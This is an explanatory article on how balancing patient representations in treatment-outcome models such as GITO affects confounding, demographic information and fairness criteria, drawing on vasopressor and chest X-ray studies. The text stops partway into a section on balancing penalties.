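# What balancing patient representations does to demographic and clinical information, and how to test it

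## The problem: comparing treatments without losing the patient

Treatment outcome prediction uses machine learning to estimate how a particular patient would fare under each of several treatments, usually from hospital records rather than a randomized trial. Many models use a neural network, the encoder, to compress the patient's record into a vector of numbers, the representation. A second network then predicts outcomes from that vector. Developers often train the encoder so that the vectors of treated and untreated patients look alike, aiming to make the two groups comparable, as randomization would. Some developers also say that the vector no longer separates patients by sex or ethnicity but still holds the physiology a doctor needs.

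Vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, show why such a vector would be useful. Doctors in intensive care usually try fluids first and turn to a vasopressor if fluids fail. Patients who get the drug are therefore sicker than those who don't, and more of them would die even if the drug helped every one of them. Lee, Kothari and colleagues (2012), in *What matters during a hypotensive episode*, studied 3,163 patients who each had one episode of mean blood pressure below 60 mmHg. Patients given vasopressors had shorter and shallower episodes, but their odds of dying in hospital were 2.86 times as high as those of other patients, and 2.44 times as high after the researchers adjusted for each patient's estimated chance of getting the drug. Mermiri, Mavrovounis and colleagues (2023), in *Association of vasopressors with mortality in critically ill patients with COVID-19*,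 pooled 22 studies covering 8,034 patients and found 4.3 times the risk of death with vasopressors. They say severity of illness may explain the association but also point to harmful effects of the drugs, and the raw comparison is consistent with both explanations.

Adjusting for differences between patients can reverse a comparison. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares patients given norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, with patients given epinephrine as well. In hospital, 44.7% of those on both drugs died, against 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. But the epinephrine group was sicker at the start, with a median blood lactate (a marker of shock) of 4.8 mmol/L against 3.0. After adjusting for 24 baseline characteristics, the researchers estimated 9.66 percentage points fewer deaths with epinephrine,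 with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. In a second database, the same analysis gave 0.73 points more deaths, with an interval from 26 points fewer to 28 points more. The raw death rates are probably misleading, though the adjusted estimates are fragile.

Blood pressure biases the comparison because it influences who gets the drug, but doctors also use it to judge whether a particular patient needs the drug. An encoder that erased every difference in blood pressure between treated and untreated patients would remove both the bias and the information doctors need for that judgment.

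### Confounders and the outcome nobody sees

A confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome; severity of illness is the usual example in intensive care. Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what a confounder distorts. $Y(1)$ is the outcome a patient would have with the treatment, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome the same patient would have without it. The individual treatment effect is the difference, $Y(1)-Y(0)$. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can observe this difference, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not.

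The bias in a raw comparison then has an exact form. With $T=1$ for treated patients and $T=0$ for untreated ones:

$$E[Y\mid T=1]-E[Y\mid T=0]=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid T=1]-E[Y(0)\mid T=0]}_{\text{difference that was there anyway}}$$

In an invented example, the treated patients would have had a mean pressure of 55 mmHg without the drug, the drug adds 10, and the untreated patients have a mean of 75. The raw comparison is 65 against 75, so the drug appears to *lower* pressure by 10. That difference of −10 is the drug's effect of +10 plus a prior gap of −20 between the groups.

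At best, a model can estimate the average treatment effect among similar patients, $\tau(x)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$, where $x$ stands for their recorded characteristics. *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (2023) uses this quantity as a workable substitute for the individual effect. Two patients with identical records get the same estimate, even if they would respond very differently. Compression makes this worse because every detail the encoder discards widens the set of patients who count as similar. An encoder that discarded everything would leave only the population average.

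### Three assumptions that no encoder can supply

Hospital records support a causal conclusion only under assumptions about how the data arose. Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that these assumptions are necessary whichever method the analyst uses, so a better way of balancing cannot replace them.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the recorded treatment: $Y=Y(t)$ whenever $T=t$. This requires the treatment to be one well-defined intervention. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives an example of failure in which an older and a newer radiotherapy machine deliver the same planned dose with different accuracy, and so with different results. A yes/no column for "vasopressor" raises a similar concern because it covers several drugs and a wide range of doses. The standard formulation also requires that one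 patient's treatment not affect another patient's outcome.

Overlap means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If doctors always give a vasopressor at a mean pressure of 35 mmHg, the records contain no untreated patients at that pressure, and any forecast of how such patients would do without the drug is extrapolation. Analysts often discard patients near these extremes. In the septic-shock study, Zhang and colleagues dropped 620 of 3,035 eligible patients because their estimated probability of receiving at least one of the drug strategies was below 1% or above 99%.

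The third assumption, no unmeasured confounding, is the hardest to defend. It requires the record to contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A doctor may start a vasopressor because a patient looks grey and clammy, but not record that. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that a missing confounder can give the estimated effect the wrong sign, and that checking for one is generally difficult. Balancing does not help, because an encoder can use only what is in the record.

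Adding more variables makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but it can also make treatment so predictable that overlap weakens (*Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records*, 2023).

### Three claims about one vector

An encoder $f$ turns a patient's history $H$ into a representation $B=f(H)$. Treatment balancing trains $f$ so that $B$ has the same distribution in every treatment group, typically by minimizing the model's prediction error plus a penalty for any mismatch between groups. Descriptions of such models often conflate three claims.

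One claim, which balancing directly targets, is that $B$ no longer contains information about the treatment: $P(B\mid T=1)=P(B\mid T=0)$. Someone who saw only $B$ could guess whether the patient had received a vasopressor no better than someone who knew only how common vasopressors are.

Another is demographic invariance, which means that $B$ has the same distribution in men and women, or in every ethnic group. The equation has the same form, but the groups are different.

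Another claim is that $B$ retains the information in the patient's record that predicts the outcome. In the ideal case, $E[Y(t)\mid H]=E[Y(t)\mid B]$ for each treatment $t$, so using the full record $H$ would not improve the forecast.

Treatment balance, demographic invariance and keeping the predictors of the outcome are separate properties, and none implies another. An encoder that gives every patient the same vector reveals neither treatment nor sex, but the vector is useless for predicting differences in patients' outcomes. If a hospital treats men and women at equal rates, an encoder that outputs only the patient's sex is perfectly balanced for treatment but not demographically invariant. An encoder that passes the whole record through unchanged keeps every predictor of the outcome but hides none of the patient's recorded information.

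The vasopressor case is even harder because a representation can't be perfectly balanced and also keep all the information about the outcome. Suppose treated patients would have lower expected blood pressure, on average, than untreated patients even if both groups received the same treatment. Then any vector that is sufficient to compute each patient's expected pressure must have a different distribution in the two groups. A model can still achieve approximate balance and produce a useful forecast, but how well it does each has to be measured.

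### Why deleting the columns is not enough

Fairness through unawareness means deleting columns such as sex or ethnicity before training to keep a model from using them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, judge this ineffective because other variables in the data often correlate strongly with the deleted ones.

In intensive care those other variables include the vital signs. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, trained classifiers to predict a patient's recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They first matched the groups on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, so that the classifiers could not simply exploit differences in those. For Black and White patients, 844 in each group, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.74. (AUROC is the chance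 that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Part of the signal came from the equipment. Pulse oximeters measure oxygen through the skin, and skin colour affects the reading. But when the researchers used only measurements from inside an artery, which avoid much of that problem, the AUROC was still 0.64. An AUROC of 0.74 is far too low to identify anyone's ethnicity with confidence, but it is enough for a network to pick up a pattern that differs between groups. Removing vital signs isn't a practical solution because intensive care models need them, as Velichkovska and colleagues also conclude.

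Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether deleting an input has changed a model's predictions. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two otherwise matching models on emergency department visits, one with race as an input and one without. Their AUROCs were 0.839 and 0.838, yet including race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1% for Black patients and 5.0% for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9% for White patients.

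### The running example: GITO

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the septic-shock researchers, address the double role of blood pressure in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*. They ask whether an encoder can reduce confounding without discarding the detail that makes a forecast specific to one patient. Earlier models mostly relied on adversarial balancing, which trains the encoder to prevent a second network from identifying the treatment. Their model, GITO (Generalized and Interpretable Treatment Outcome), instead penalizes a statistical distance between small random subsets of the treatment groups, a method the team calls sMMD.

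The study uses three cohorts:

| Cohort | Patients | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 25,186 | Intensive care records from one Boston hospital, for stays of 30 to 60 hours |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 2,597 | Dutch intensive care records, for stays of the same length |
| Simulated tumour growth | 10,000 | Artificial patients with known outcomes under every treatment |

The MIMIC-III cohort has 25,186 patients, but each experiment on it used a random sample of 5,000, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The sample in the cohort table has 3,560 patients of European descent, 383 of African descent, 143 Latino patients and 119 Asian patients, so any statement about the smaller groups rests on far fewer people than the full cohort.

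The researchers use a simulated cohort because real records never contain the outcome under the treatment a patient didn't receive. The simulator computes that outcome and lets the researchers set how strongly tumour size influences treatment, from random assignment to severe confounding. The simulated patients have no sex or ethnicity, though, and the published table for the Amsterdam cohort lists age and gender but not ethnicity, so only MIMIC-III can be used to test claims about ethnic groups.

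GITO covers two treatments in the intensive care data, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, each recorded hour by hour as given or not given. The main outcome is diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, which the model forecasts up to six hours ahead. (For a single illustrative patient with septic shock, the team forecast mean pressure instead.)

Treatment can change every hour, and a vasopressor given now changes the blood pressure that guides the next decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding at each step, given the patient's history so far. They concede that hourly data may be too coarse for a drug that acts within minutes. This limits forecasting and may also cause confounding, because an hourly average can hide a sudden drop in blood pressure that prompts treatment.

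Age, gender and ethnicity are *inputs* to GITO's encoder. At each hour $t$ it computes

$$B_t=f(\bar X_t\oplus \bar Y_t\oplus V,\ \bar A_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar X_t$ holds the vital signs and laboratory values so far, $\bar Y_t$ the past outcomes, $\bar A_{t-1}$ the past treatments and $V$ the fixed characteristics, including those three; the symbol $\oplus$ means joining the lists end to end. The training penalty refers to treatment groups only. If gender and ethnicity do vanish from $B_t$, they vanish as a by-product.

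The team claims that GITO preserves clinically decisive variables while its representation shows no clustering by gender or ethnicity. They credit the model with "demographic neutrality" but treat age as legitimate physiology.

The paper's cohort table gives a reason for caution about ethnicity. Diastolic pressure over the first 24 hours averaged 60.0 mmHg in White patients, 61.8 in Asian patients, 65.1 in Black patients and 65.8 in Hispanic patients, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 11 within each group. If the values are normally distributed, ranking patients by diastolic pressure alone would separate Black from White patients with an AUROC of about 0.64. A representation that accurately encoded diastolic pressure, which GITO has to predict, would carry that much information about ethnicity too.

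### What would count as fair

Demographic invariance is a property of the vector representing a patient, while fairness criteria usually apply to predictions, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The three criteria that matter here are demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. Xu and colleagues illustrate the first two with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the same alarm can illustrate calibration. Let $S$ be the patient's group, $Y=1$ if the patient develops sepsis, $\hat Y=1$ if the alarm sounds, and $R$ the predicted risk behind the alarm.

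- Demographic parity requires $P(\hat Y=1\mid S=s)$ to be the same in every group. The alarm sounds for the same share of Black and White patients.
- Equalized odds requires $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=s)$ to be the same in every group, for $y=0$ and $y=1$. Among patients who develop sepsis the alarm catches the same share of each group, and among patients who do not it sounds falsely equally often.
- Calibration by group requires $P(Y=1\mid R=r,S=s)=r$. Of the Black patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% develop sepsis, and the same holds for the White patients.

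Calibration depends heavily on what the model predicts. Velichkovska and colleagues cite Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, which was a poor stand-in for illness.

GITO's main output is a pressure in mmHg, so demographic parity and equalized odds apply to it only after someone picks a cutoff, such as an alert when the forecast falls below 50. Calibration is easier to apply. Among patients with a forecast of 60, the actual pressure should average 60 in every group.

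A developer generally cannot satisfy all the criteria at once. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another develop sepsis. A perfectly accurate alarm would sound for 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, which satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. Forcing the alarm rates to match would mean missing real cases in the first group or raising false alarms in the second.

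## Choosing which groups should look alike

A matching penalty makes representations look alike only across the groups the developer compares. These can be treated and untreated patients, men and women, or men and women who had the same outcome. As before, $B$ is the representation, $T$ the treatment, $S$ the demographic group and $Y$ the outcome.

| Target | Groups that must look alike | Condition |
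|---|---|---|
| Treatment balance | Treated and untreated patients | $P(B\mid T=1)=P(B\mid T=0)$ |
| Marginal demographic invariance | Whole demographic groups | $P(B\mid S=s)=P(B)$ for every $s$ |
| Class-conditional demographic invariance | Demographic groups among patients with the same outcome | $P(B\mid Y=y,S=s)=P(B\mid Y=y)$ for every $y$ and $s$ |

GITO's penalty enforces only treatment balance, but Zhang and colleagues' claim about gender and ethnicity amounts to marginal invariance. They base it on a plot of MIMIC-III representations in which the colours for gender and ethnicity look evenly mixed.

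### Why treatment balance does not hide sex

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 men and 1,000 women and gives a vasopressor to 40% of each. An encoder produces a representation $B$ that contains only the patient's sex. Half of the 800 treated patients and half of the 1,200 untreated patients are men, so $B$ has the same distribution in both groups. The penalty is therefore zero, and making it stronger changes nothing, even though $B$ reveals every patient's sex.

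Now suppose doctors treat 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Men then make up 75% of treated patients but 33% of untreated ones. The sex-only vector is no longer balanced, so the penalty pushes the encoder to drop it. Treatment balancing therefore removes some demographic information when treatment rates differ between groups.

Even when sex is strongly associated with treatment, balancing may not remove all information about it. Suppose 500 of the men are mildly ill, of whom 200 get the drug, and the other 500 are severely ill, of whom 400 do. If the encoder outputs 1 for mildly ill men and 0 for everyone else, doctors treat 40% of the patients in each group (200 of 500 and 600 of 1,500), so this vector is perfectly balanced too. But it still carries information about sex, because every patient with a 1 is a man and two thirds of those with a 0 are women.

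The same reasoning applies to ethnicity in GITO. How much information about ethnicity the penalty removes depends on how treatment differed between ethnic groups in MIMIC-III and on what other information the encoder stores with it.

### What demographic invariance guarantees

A developer who wants demographic invariance has to train for it directly and choose between its marginal and class-conditional forms. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) links each form to a standard fairness criterion.

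Suppose the predicted risk is $R=h(B)$, where the function $h$ does not use the patient's group. If $B$ has the same distribution in men and women, then so does anything computed from $B$ alone, including $R$ and any alarm that sounds when $R$ passes a common cutoff. Marginal invariance therefore implies demographic parity. By the same argument, applied separately to patients who develop sepsis and patients who don't, class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds.

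Neither implication holds in reverse. An alarm satisfies demographic parity if the same share of each group scores above the cutoff, even if the scores are otherwise distributed differently. Invariance is a much stronger condition because it requires the whole representation to have the same distribution in each group.

If GITO's $B$ were marginally invariant to ethnicity, the average forecast under any given treatment plan would be the same for White and Black patients. But diastolic pressure in the MIMIC-III cohort averaged 60.0 mmHg in White patients and 65.1 in Black patients. If these averages also hold among patients who follow the plan, an average forecast of 62 would be 2 mmHg too high for White patients and about 3 too low for Black patients. Any other common average would either divide the 5.1 mmHg of error differently between the groups or increase the total.

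Both forms of invariance conflict with calibration by group when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. If sepsis has a prevalence of 10% in one group and 30% in the other, a risk score calibrated in each group must average 10% in the first and 30% in the second. Marginal invariance forces the two averages to be equal, so the score cannot be calibrated in both groups.

The conflict with class-conditional invariance takes one more step. Let $m_1$ be the average predicted risk among patients who develop sepsis and $m_0$ the average among those who don't. Class-conditional invariance makes both numbers the same in each group. A group with prevalence $p$ then has an average predicted risk of $p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$, and calibration requires this to equal $p$. Subtracting the equation for one group from the equation for the other gives

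$$0.3-0.1=(0.3-0.1)(m_1-m_0),$$

so $m_1-m_0=1$. That is possible only if every patient who develops sepsis has a predicted risk of 100% and every other patient has a predicted risk of 0%. An ordinary, imperfect score might have $m_1=0.52$ and $m_0=0.12$. It would predict an average risk of 16% where the truth is 10%, and 24% where the truth is 30%. If the groups are the same size, the errors cancel and the score looks right on average.

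*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general version of this result. It also shows that a developer cannot avoid the choice by requiring both forms of invariance. Each group is a mixture of patients with and without sepsis. If class-conditional invariance holds, the groups differ only in the proportions of that mixture. If marginal invariance also holds, a group with 10% sepsis and a group with 30% sepsis must have the same distribution of $B$. This is possible only if patients with and without sepsis have the same distribution of vectors, in which case the representation carries no information about sepsis.

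The calibration conflict applies to the risk score as a whole. Parikh and colleagues point out that a calibrated score can still give equal error rates across groups once someone picks a cutoff.

### How many errors demographic parity forces

Marginal invariance also limits accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence between the groups.

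Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the prevalence in each group, $e_0$ and $e_1$ the error rates, and $q$ the share of patients for whom the alarm sounds, which parity makes the same in both. If the alarm sounds more often than the condition occurs, the surplus alarms must be false. If it sounds less often, it must miss the shortfall. Either way $e_s\ge|q-\pi_s|$. Adding the two groups and using the triangle inequality gives

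$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |q-\pi_0|+|q-\pi_1|\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|.$$

With prevalences of 10% and 30%, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. The choice of $q$ determines who bears the errors:

| Alarms per 100 patients in each group | Fewest errors per 100, group with 10% prevalence | Fewest errors per 100, group with 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 missed cases |
| 20 | 10 false alarms | 10 missed cases |
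| 30 | 20 false alarms | 0 |

Even a model that could otherwise have been perfect would make these errors, and a real model makes more. At least one group will have an error rate of 10% or higher, whatever the developer does.

Overall accuracy can hide these errors because the bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If two groups the size of GITO's European-descent and African-descent samples (3,560 and 383 patients) had sepsis rates of 10% and 30%, respectively, an alarm could satisfy parity by making no errors in the larger group and missing two thirds of the sepsis cases in the smaller one. Its overall error rate would be about 2%.

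If parity holds only approximately, the bound shrinks by the remaining gap in alarm rates. Class-conditional invariance imposes no such bound, because a perfect alarm satisfies equalized odds whatever each group's prevalence.

### What happens when prevalence changes

A hospital may deploy a model on patients who differ from the training cohort. When the outcome rate in each group changes, class-conditional invariance still holds, but marginal invariance generally doesn't.

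Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women develop sepsis, and an encoder outputs 1 for 80% of patients who develop it and 10% of those who do not, regardless of sex. In each group 24% of patients get a 1, so both forms of invariance hold. At a second hospital, 40% of men develop sepsis and the rate in women is still 20%. The encoder still outputs 1 for 80% of men with sepsis and 10% of men without it, so class-conditional invariance holds, but 38% of men now get a 1, compared with 24% of women.

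Parikh and colleagues tested this by training on data in which both groups had the same prevalence, then testing on data in which the groups' prevalences differed by increasing amounts. Under marginal matching, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional matching, this gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as it should when one group has more cases, while the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

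The guarantee depends on the condition looking the same within each group at the new hospital as at the old one. If the new hospital admits women with sepsis at a later stage, their records will differ and class-conditional invariance can fail too. Calibration gaps grew under every method in these tests, including ordinary training, because a score calibrated for one prevalence is wrong at another.

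### What matching cost in experiments

Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary training with both forms of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets are standard non-medical fairness benchmarks. In the Dutch census data, for example, the model predicts whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the groups are women and men. The X-ray tasks use CheXpert, a large public collection, to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), again with sex as the group.

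To produce a large difference in prevalence, the team removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. In the Dutch training data, this left a prevalence of 20% in women and 62% in men. For edema, the prevalence in the test data was 20.5% in women and 30.9% in men.

The matching method, Fair Normalizing Flows, estimates the probability density of the representation in each group and penalizes the difference between them. The tabular experiments took 1,800 training runs and the X-ray experiments took 60, with three random seeds for each setting. The results below are for the strongest matching. Each cell gives the results for ordinary training, marginal matching and class-conditional matching, in that order.

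| Dataset | AUROC for the task | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.23 |
| Adult income | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.23 / 0.15 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.29 |
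| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.09 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.20 |
| CheXpert edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| CheXpert cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.05 |

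The demographic-parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions, and the equalized-odds gap is the difference in their error rates. The calibration gap is the difference in how far each group's average prediction is from its actual prevalence.

On the tabular data, as the proofs predict, marginal matching nearly equalized positive predictions, lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, and widened the equalized-odds gap on every dataset except COMPAS. The Dutch dataset shows why. The outcome's prevalence is 20% in women and 62% in men, so their vectors can have the same overall distribution only if women and men *with the same outcome* get different vectors. Among people with the same outcome, a newly trained classifier could still predict sex from the matched representation with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 after ordinary training.

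Class-conditional matching looks much better in these averages. It lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, which has only 400 test rows. But a seed-by-seed table in the same paper shows worse results for what appears to be the same setting. There, the gap is 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, rather than 0.08, and 0.06 to 0.07 on Dutch, rather than 0.03. The two tables may describe different model configurations. Their figures for marginal matching agree, so the evidence that marginal matching does harm is stronger than the evidence that class-conditional matching repairs it.

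The effects were milder in the X-ray data, where both forms of matching lowered AUROC by about 0.01 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap. One likely reason is that edema prevalence differed by about 10 percentage points, a quarter of the difference in the Dutch data. Another is that the representation from ordinary training contained far more information about sex than the task needed, enough for a classifier to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.98.

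Calibration still got worse. After ordinary training, the predicted risk of edema was right on average for women and 1.3 percentage points too low for men. Marginal matching made it 6.9 points too high for women and 3.2 points too low for men. Class-conditional matching made it 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 points too low for men. A doctor who reads the score as a probability would overestimate the risk in women and underestimate it in men.

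None of these representations was fully invariant. After marginal matching, classifiers could still predict the group with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. Removing all group information might therefore reduce performance more than the table shows.

**A small equalized-odds gap can be misleading.** On the Adult dataset, marginal matching gave a gap of 0.40 at a cutoff chosen on validation data, but only 0.06 at the default cutoff of 0.5. At 0.5 the model made few positive predictions for any group, so error rates could not differ much between groups.

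A small equalized-odds gap doesn't prove that the encoder has removed demographic information. When Parikh and colleagues used adversarial training on the X-rays instead of Fair Normalizing Flows, the gap for edema was 0.03, yet a classifier could still predict sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.95. They suspect that in earlier reports of successful demographic removal, the penalty likewise regularized the model but did not erase group information.

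### The case for removing only part of the information

If complete marginal invariance does harm and ordinary training stores more about sex than it needs, a developer might settle for something in between. Parikh and colleagues ran marginal matching on edema at several strengths:

| Matching strength | AUROC for edema | AUROC for reading sex | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
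|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

The weakest setting made sex much harder to predict from the representation and hardly changed accuracy or calibration. Compression may explain part of the drop in sex prediction, since in a smaller exploratory run, compressing the representation with no fairness penalty cut the AUROC for predicting sex to between 0.55 and 0.80. The middle setting gave the smallest equalized-odds gap, and stronger matching widened it again. Calibration worsened with each increase in strength, so the best setting depends on whether the hospital needs equal error rates or trustworthy probabilities.

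Matsui Smola and Smola explain why the equalized-odds gap cannot keep shrinking along with the parity gap. For a yes/no alarm, let TPR be the share of true cases it catches and FPR the share of other patients for whom it sounds falsely. In each group,

$$|\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}|\ \le\ \frac{\text{demographic-parity gap}+\text{equalized-odds gap}}{|\pi_0-\pi_1|}.$$

The left side measures how useful the alarm is. For edema, the prevalences differ by about 0.10. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.83 typically allows a TPR about 0.5 above the FPR. The two gaps must then add up to at least 0.05. At the strongest setting they add up to 0.057, which left almost no room to reduce one without increasing the other or making the alarm less useful.

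By the same formula, the conflict is mild when the outcome is about equally common in both groups. With prevalences of 10% and 12%, an equally useful alarm needs gaps that add up to only 0.01. A developer should therefore compare how common the outcome is in each group before deciding whether to match the groups.

Partial removal can be applied to the final risk scores instead of the representation. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues matched only the scores of women and men. This achieved the same demographic parity as matching the whole representation, but with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71. Matching only the average score within each outcome class made the averages equal but left the equalized-odds gap at 0.05 to 0.08, no real improvement on ordinary training.

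Matsui Smola and Smola found something similar on income and reoffending data. The encoders they trained to hide the group mostly fell well short of the best possible trade-off. They reached that trade-off over part of the range by applying a separate cutoff for each group, with some randomization, to an ordinary score. A hospital using this method would have to use a patient's group, and chance, to decide whether to sound an alarm, which many would find hard to accept.

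### Patients with the same outcome may not be equally ill

Parikh and colleagues object that class-conditional matching treats all patients with the same outcome as interchangeable. For example, 60% of septic patients in one group might be severely ill, but only 20% in another. This could happen if doctors systematically diagnose one group later, as Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*.

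Class-conditional invariance requires the vectors of septic patients to have the same distribution in both groups. An encoder can achieve this by discarding severity, or by giving a "severe" vector to the same share of septic patients in each group. Suppose 60% of septic patients in the first group and 20% in the second are severely ill, and the encoder gives the "severe" vector to 40% in each. A third of the severely ill patients in the first group then look moderately ill, and a quarter of the moderately ill patients in the second look severely ill. The same vector now represents a different mix of severities in each group, and we can't detect this from the label "sepsis".

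Losing information about severity matters more for choosing a treatment than for diagnosis. A model that only detects sepsis may work without it, but a doctor needs it to decide on a vasopressor.

Comparing patients with the same outcome is harder for treatment models than it was in these classification experiments. For GITO's pressure forecasts, a developer would have to define "the same outcome" as a band of pressures. The patients would also need to have the same treatment, because a pressure of 65 on a vasopressor indicates a sicker patient than a pressure of 65 without one. Dividing the 119 Asian patients in GITO's sample among five bands of pressure and four combinations of vasopressor and ventilation would leave about six patients per cell at any one hour, far too few to estimate a distribution.

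### When removal can improve accuracy

Some developers remove demographic information hoping to improve predictions, especially for a group on which the model performs poorly. Jones and colleagues prove that this does not improve predictions when the model's future patients resemble those in its training data.

The information in a record can be divided into features of the illness and features of the demographic group. An ordinary, well-trained model uses the group features only if they help predict the outcome in the training data. Removing them therefore has an effect only if they are useful in training, but it is harmless only if they are useless when the model is deployed. Both conditions cannot hold when training and deployment data have the same distribution.

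The proof assumes that ordinary training ignores useless features. A model trained on little data may learn to use them by chance, and removing them could then help. This may matter in intensive care, because each GITO experiment on MIMIC-III used fewer than 3,600 patients for training.

To test the theory, Jones and colleagues trained 660 image classifiers on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. The datasets gave eleven pairings of a disease task with a demographic attribute such as age, sex or race. The team compared ordinary training with an adversarial method for marginal invariance and with the class-conditional method of *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). When test images came from the same source as training images, both methods left accuracy unchanged or lower in each group for all eleven pairings.

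The researchers then biased the training data against one group and tested on clean data. They changed half of that group's positive cases in one of three ways: blurring the images, deleting them or labelling them as healthy. Marginal removal clearly helped the disadvantaged group only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to identify from them. It helped little or not at all when cases were deleted or mislabelled.

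Across all three biases, the change in accuracy after removing group information rose with a classifier's AUROC for predicting group membership, with rank correlations of 0.60 in the unaltered group and 0.56 in the biased one. Where group membership was hard to predict, removal substantially reduced accuracy in both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint group information is more tightly entangled with signs of disease, making it hard for an encoder to remove one without the other.

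Nobody has shown that this pattern carries over from images to vital signs. If it does, removal could also hurt in intensive care, where Velichkovska and colleagues could tell Black from White patients with an AUROC of only 0.74. That is in the lower half of the range Jones and colleagues studied, where removal tended to hurt.

The effect of skin colour on pulse oximeters shows why the source of a difference matters. The same illness can look different in Black and White patients, much as in the blurring experiment. But the test images in that experiment had no blur, whereas a hospital that deploys a model will usually keep using the same kind of oximeter. A model that retains information about ethnicity might learn to correct for the oximeter's error. Without that information, it would have to treat the same reading as equally reliable in everyone.

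## Training the encoder to match treatment groups

Once a developer has chosen which groups should look alike, the encoder needs a training signal that penalizes differences between them. Treatment models usually add this penalty to the prediction error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_Y+\lambda\,\mathcal L_B$$

Here $\mathcal L_Y$ is the error, usually the mean squared error, in forecasting the next outcome from the representation and the treatment the patient received. The balancing term $\mathcal L_B$ measures how much the representations differ between treatment groups, and $\lambda$ is the weight on this term.

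Minimizing the balancing term is not enough to remove confounding, because an encoder can do it by giving every patient the same vector. The outcome network's only useful input is then the treatment, so the model reproduces the confounded comparison. In the earlier invented example, it would estimate that the drug lowers pressure by 10 mmHg.

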